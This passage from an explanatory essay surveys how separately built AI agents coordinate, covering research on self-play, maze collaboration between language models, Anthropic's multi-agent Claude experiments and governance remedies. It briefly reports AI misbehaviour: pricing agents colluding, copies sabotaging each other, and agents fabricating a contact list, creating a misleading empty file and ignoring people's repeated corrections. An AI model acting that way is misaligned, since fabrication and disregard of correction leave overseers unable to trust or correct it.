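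Agents trained by self-play did poorly with partners from other training runs, while agents trained with a fixed amount of error did well with partners who had the same amount. When the amounts differed, the pair did only as well as two agents with the less accurate information. Training with varying amounts of error solved this problem in the 16-round game, where an agent with exact information and one with very poor information did about as well as two agents with exact information. It made little difference in the one-round game, where neither agent can learn from the other.

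The agents also coped fairly well when they were unsure how accurate their partner's information was. But when only one of the two had trained with varying amounts of error, the pair did hardly better than if neither had. The method therefore still depends on both developers training in the same way and sharing assumptions about how versions of the task may differ, though they don't have to share the task itself. Anwar and colleagues call their investigations preliminary, and all their tests used small games.

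### Agreeing on how to agree

Choosing a training method is itself a coordination game between developers. In the ten-lever game, an off-belief agent earns nothing with an other-play agent, because they pull different levers. The developers can't just agree to use the best method, because which method is best depends on the task, and off-belief learning does better in Hanabi. They would first have to agree on which tasks to compare the methods on, and then on how to weigh the results, and each agreement seems to need an earlier one.

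Sharing a method may not be enough either, since two runs of other-play can produce equally good policies that don't work together. If the developers can agree on a rule for breaking such ties, they could presumably also have agreed on which lever to pull.

The regress is less damaging if developers already share something, such as a published standard or a method that everybody in the field knows. They may also converge on a method gradually, as people did on language. A single agreement on a method can also cover thousands of tasks that nobody has thought of yet, whereas an agreement on which lever to pull covers only one. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the shared algorithm stands in for a general approach that people have in common. If so, assuming a shared algorithm is reasonable to the extent that developers think alike.

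### Does the problem need a distribution of partners?

One view is that there is no best way to coordinate with strangers until someone specifies how likely each kind of stranger is. In the left-right game, for example, going left works well if most partners go left and badly if most go right, and nothing in the game makes either kind of partner more likely. Ad hoc teamwork specifies these likelihoods explicitly by looking for the best response to a given distribution of teammates.

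It is hard to say where the distribution over partners should come from, because partners may also be learning, and their strategies then depend on what they expect from the agent. Loftin and Oliehoek note that this makes the beliefs circular, because the agent's beliefs must allow for the partner's true beliefs about the agent, which in turn depend on the agent's own. Designing for a given distribution can also preserve poor coordination. For example, an agent built for partners from self-play has to avoid the 0.9 lever, although everyone would do better if they all chose it.

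The opposing view is that reasonable restrictions on the partner can replace a distribution over partners. If both designers want their agents to work with strangers, and neither can rely on arbitrary labels, the 0.9 lever is the right choice without any estimate of how many people pull it. In the left-right game, the same argument only supports tossing a coin, because the two sides are interchangeable. The argument also fails when the partner's designer has not accepted the restrictions.

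The two views differ mainly in what they assume a designer can know. A company whose delivery robots will join existing traffic can record how other vehicles behave and estimate the distribution of that behavior. Two companies launching new kinds of robot in the same month have no such behavior to record, so each has to make assumptions about how the other's designers think.

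## What can go wrong when separately built AI systems meet?

Suppose those two companies' robots keep blocking each other in doorways, although neither company gains from the delay. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls this miscoordination, which occurs when agents have the same clear objective but fail to align their behaviour to achieve it. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as when several companies' agents exhaust a resource they all need. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as when pricing agents keep prices high together.

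The goals don't have to be identical. Two driverless cars on the same road might each gain a little by getting ahead, but both would lose far more in a collision, so Hammond and colleagues treat the cars' goals as practically the same.

### Which way to pull over

Hammond and colleagues built an example from the rules for letting an ambulance pass, which require drivers to move right in the United States and left in India. They further trained one copy of OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 on the American rules and another on the Indian rules. In each simulation, an ambulance came up behind two cars on a two-lane road, each controlled by one of these models. GPT-4 Vision described the scene in words, and each driving model chose an action such as "move to right lane". A run failed if the two choices together blocked the ambulance.

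The specialised models failed in 31 of 40 runs, while two ordinary GPT-3.5 models failed in 2 of 40. The experiment had no pair in which both models had learned the same country's rules, so it can't show how many failures came from the extra training. Hammond and colleagues also note that it left out real sensors and continuous steering. They deliberately trained the models on conflicting rules, so the result shows that language models can have incompatible conventions when they meet, but not how often commercial products do.

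Communication should prevent many such failures. If agents share a goal and can talk, one can announce what it will do and the others can follow, since none of them gains by lying. Hammond and colleagues expect the remaining failures to occur when agents must decide in a split second, when communicating takes too many resources, or when agents don't realise they need to agree on something.

### Half a maze each

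Agents that can talk may still fail, as Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, found when they tested 32 language models on small mazes. Each of two agents gets a map of the same 6-by-6 maze with about half the squares hidden, and the two maps together show everything. The agents have up to 50 turns to talk their way from start to goal, and both must agree on each move. Nothing tells them how to describe the maze. Their score is

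(a − b) / a

where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance that remains when they stop. A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75.

Working alone with the full map, half of the models solved nearly every maze. About a third did significantly worse when they had to combine two half-maps, still working alone. Nearly all did worse again when paired with a copy of themselves, each holding one half-map. GPT-4.1-mini could solve mazes alone but reached the goal in only 1% of its runs with a copy. Performance tended to fall most for small models distilled from larger ones (trained to imitate them). GPT-5 scored 0.99 with its copy, and the much smaller GPT-5-nano scored 0.38.

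One conversation between two copies of Grok-3 shows how this happens. One copy gave positions row first, and the other read them column first. The start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), which are the same in either order, so the copies could not detect the mistake from the first positions they discussed.

The next table shows average scores for four models from four developers. The model on the left spoke first.

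| Speaks first | With Grok-3-mini | With Gemini 2.5 Flash | With Claude Sonnet 4 | With GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

Pairs of copies of the same model average 0.67 and mixed pairs average 0.74, so these models lost nothing on average by working with another developer's model. Self-play agents in Hanabi, by contrast, did far worse with unfamiliar partners. Claude Sonnet 4 distorts the comparison somewhat, because its copies sometimes split up to explore separately, which the grading program couldn't handle. Without Claude Sonnet 4, the averages are 0.74 for copies and 0.75 for mixed pairs.

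Which model spoke first often mattered more. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 together when o3, the stronger model, began, but 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. This was partly because o3 then imitated its partner's vaguer style. The worst results came from pairs with a weak model. When GPT-4.1-mini began a conversation with Grok-3, the pair averaged 0.16 and never reached the goal.

A clear opening message helped most. In its first message, o3 typically set out a coordinate system, gave its starting position and asked for the missing squares. Davidson and colleagues had o3 write only this message, then replaced o3 with a copy of the weaker model. The score rose substantially, although o3 had seen only half the map and couldn't have worked out the route. When two weak models started the conversation, bringing in o3 helped less the longer they had been talking.

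### When every agent is the same

Larger teams have to share work as well as information. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), teams of 10 to 80 Claude agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the team shared a forum and a code repository. Agents proposed changes to the main version of the game through pull requests. Anthropic measured what share of these the team merged and how much of the code in an agent's files came from other agents.

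The older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files but often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. The share they merged fell steeply as the teams grew. With 80 agents, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, and closed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. That is weak evidence of coordination, as is a high score in an Overcooked kitchen where each cook can make soup alone. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of its work. Assigning roles or putting one agent in charge made little difference, and all the resulting games were poor.

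In an early version of the experiment, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Copies have the same trouble in one-shot games that reward them for choosing differently. Making the same choice can do more damage when they share a limited resource. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that tried to submit jobs 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. The agents were partly in conflict, since each was trying to get its own jobs accepted.

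Groups of copies also often failed to pool what they knew. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all had favoured the worse option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the better one. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so about 85% of the time, but groups of the other models managed only 17% to 36%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

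All of these agents were Claude models, so the experiments show the risks of similar agents working together more than the risks of different ones doing so. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more in their behavior, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude. In another experiment, copies with contradictory instructions sabotaged each other's work, but this was a conflict rather than a failed attempt to cooperate.

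### What a shared protocol leaves open

One remedy is to give all agents a common protocol, a fixed set of rules for exchanging messages. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol in 2024, and Google published the Agent-to-Agent protocol in 2025. Researchers had tried something similar in the 1990s with special languages for agents, but in 1998 Munindar Singh found that agents from different vendors still couldn't communicate. Davidson and colleagues argue that no protocol can anticipate every situation, and that nobody can force other people's agents to use one.

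Agents can also follow a protocol correctly and still misunderstand each other. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, give the example of a buyer's agent that sends a supplier's agent this order:

order_item = coffee, delivery_date = 03-07-2026, quantity = 18

Suppose a buyer wants 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads the order as 18 crates on 3 July. Neither agent detects an error, because every field contains a valid value. A rule that dates start with the year and quantities include a unit would prevent this mistake, but only if someone anticipates the problem and sets the rule beforehand.

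Published conventions can specify what agents should do as well as how they write messages. The H-group conventions do this for people who play Hanabi with strangers. But an agent also has to apply the conventions well, and DeepSeek-R1 often scored 0 with the human proxies even when given the basic ones. An agent must also know which conventions apply, just as a car programmed with both the American and the Indian rule has to detect which country it is in.

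In mid-2026, these remedies were at an early stage. Reid and colleagues had not yet seen organisations use explicit protocols to connect agents from different parts of their business. Identity registers and reputation systems for agents on the open internet were not yet widespread, according to the official summary of their report, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026).

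### Who can act

Reid and colleagues sort the remedies by who has authority over the agents. Applied to the coffee order, their scheme looks like this:

| Who governs the agents | Who could prevent or repair the mistake |
|---|---|
| One organisation | That organisation can change either agent and test the two together. |
| Several organisations under an agreement | The agreement can define "quantity" and say how to settle disputes. The shared platform can reject an order without a unit. Each company can restrict its own agent. |
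| Nobody governs them all | Each company can restrict its own agent, or let it deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standard. |

An agreement can also require companies to test their agents together before release, on a shared platform that resembles real use. This could reveal a clash that neither company would find alone, but it takes a lot of work. Ten developers with one agent each have 45 pairs to test. If it matters who speaks first, they have 90 tests to run, and each new version of an agent adds 18 more. The results also cover only the partners tested, and may become outdated as agents and their surroundings change after release.

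People can handle some of the problems that the tests miss. A person can approve large orders before the agent commits to them, and a contract can name an arbitrator. However, once an order has reached another company, the buyer can't cancel it alone, and people and courts settle disputes slowly. People also can't review everything that agents do. Reviewers who face too many requests start to approve them by reflex, so Reid and colleagues suggest saving human review for risky or irreversible actions and planting known errors to check that reviewers catch them.

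Agents don't always accept corrections. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes a public experiment in which one agent invented a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied it held 93 contacts. The other agents took this as proof that the list had existed and tried to recover it, even though people repeatedly told them it had never existed.

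### What has happened outside the laboratory

The driving, maze and Claude results all come from experiments. Reid and colleagues consulted companies, including online marketplaces, insurers and banks, to learn about ordinary use. They found that organisations rarely designed agents to coordinate with each other. Some customer-service systems pass a query from one agent to another, but often only one agent is active at a time.

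Most dealings between companies still have a person on at least one side. For example, Walmart uses agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, but people negotiate for the suppliers. Agents do meet by accident when they work for different employees and edit the same document or calendar. Customers have also begun to use their own agents on services designed for people.

Miscoordination is better documented within a single system. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Mert Cemri and colleagues that attributed about a third of multi-agent system failures to miscoordination. The lack of recorded failures between different organisations' agents is weak evidence that their meetings go well. Few such meetings have taken place, public databases list only incidents that became known, and companies have reason to keep quiet about the rest. Anthropic forecasts that agents could interact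 with each other more than with people before anyone understands how to make interactions between agents go well.

### Will ordinary engineering standards be enough?

One view is that miscoordination is a familiar engineering problem. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, yet it is routine because both countries follow a shared framework. GitHub's engineers, quoted by Reid and colleagues, blame failures between agents on missing structure rather than weak models. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as models become more capable, whereas conflict and collusion may get worse. GPT-5's results in the mazes and Sonnet 5's in the game project fit that expectation.

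This view is convincing for the ambulance and the coffee order, where anyone who notices the question can write down an answer. A limit on requests per agent would probably have protected the job queue too. But standards are harder to enforce on the open internet, where almost anyone can release an agent, than in aviation, where regulators can ground an airline that ignores the rules. Engineers also can't write a standard for a task that nobody has foreseen. The agent then has to notice for itself that it and its partner need to agree on something before they start. Davidson and colleagues saw o3 do this with the coordinates.
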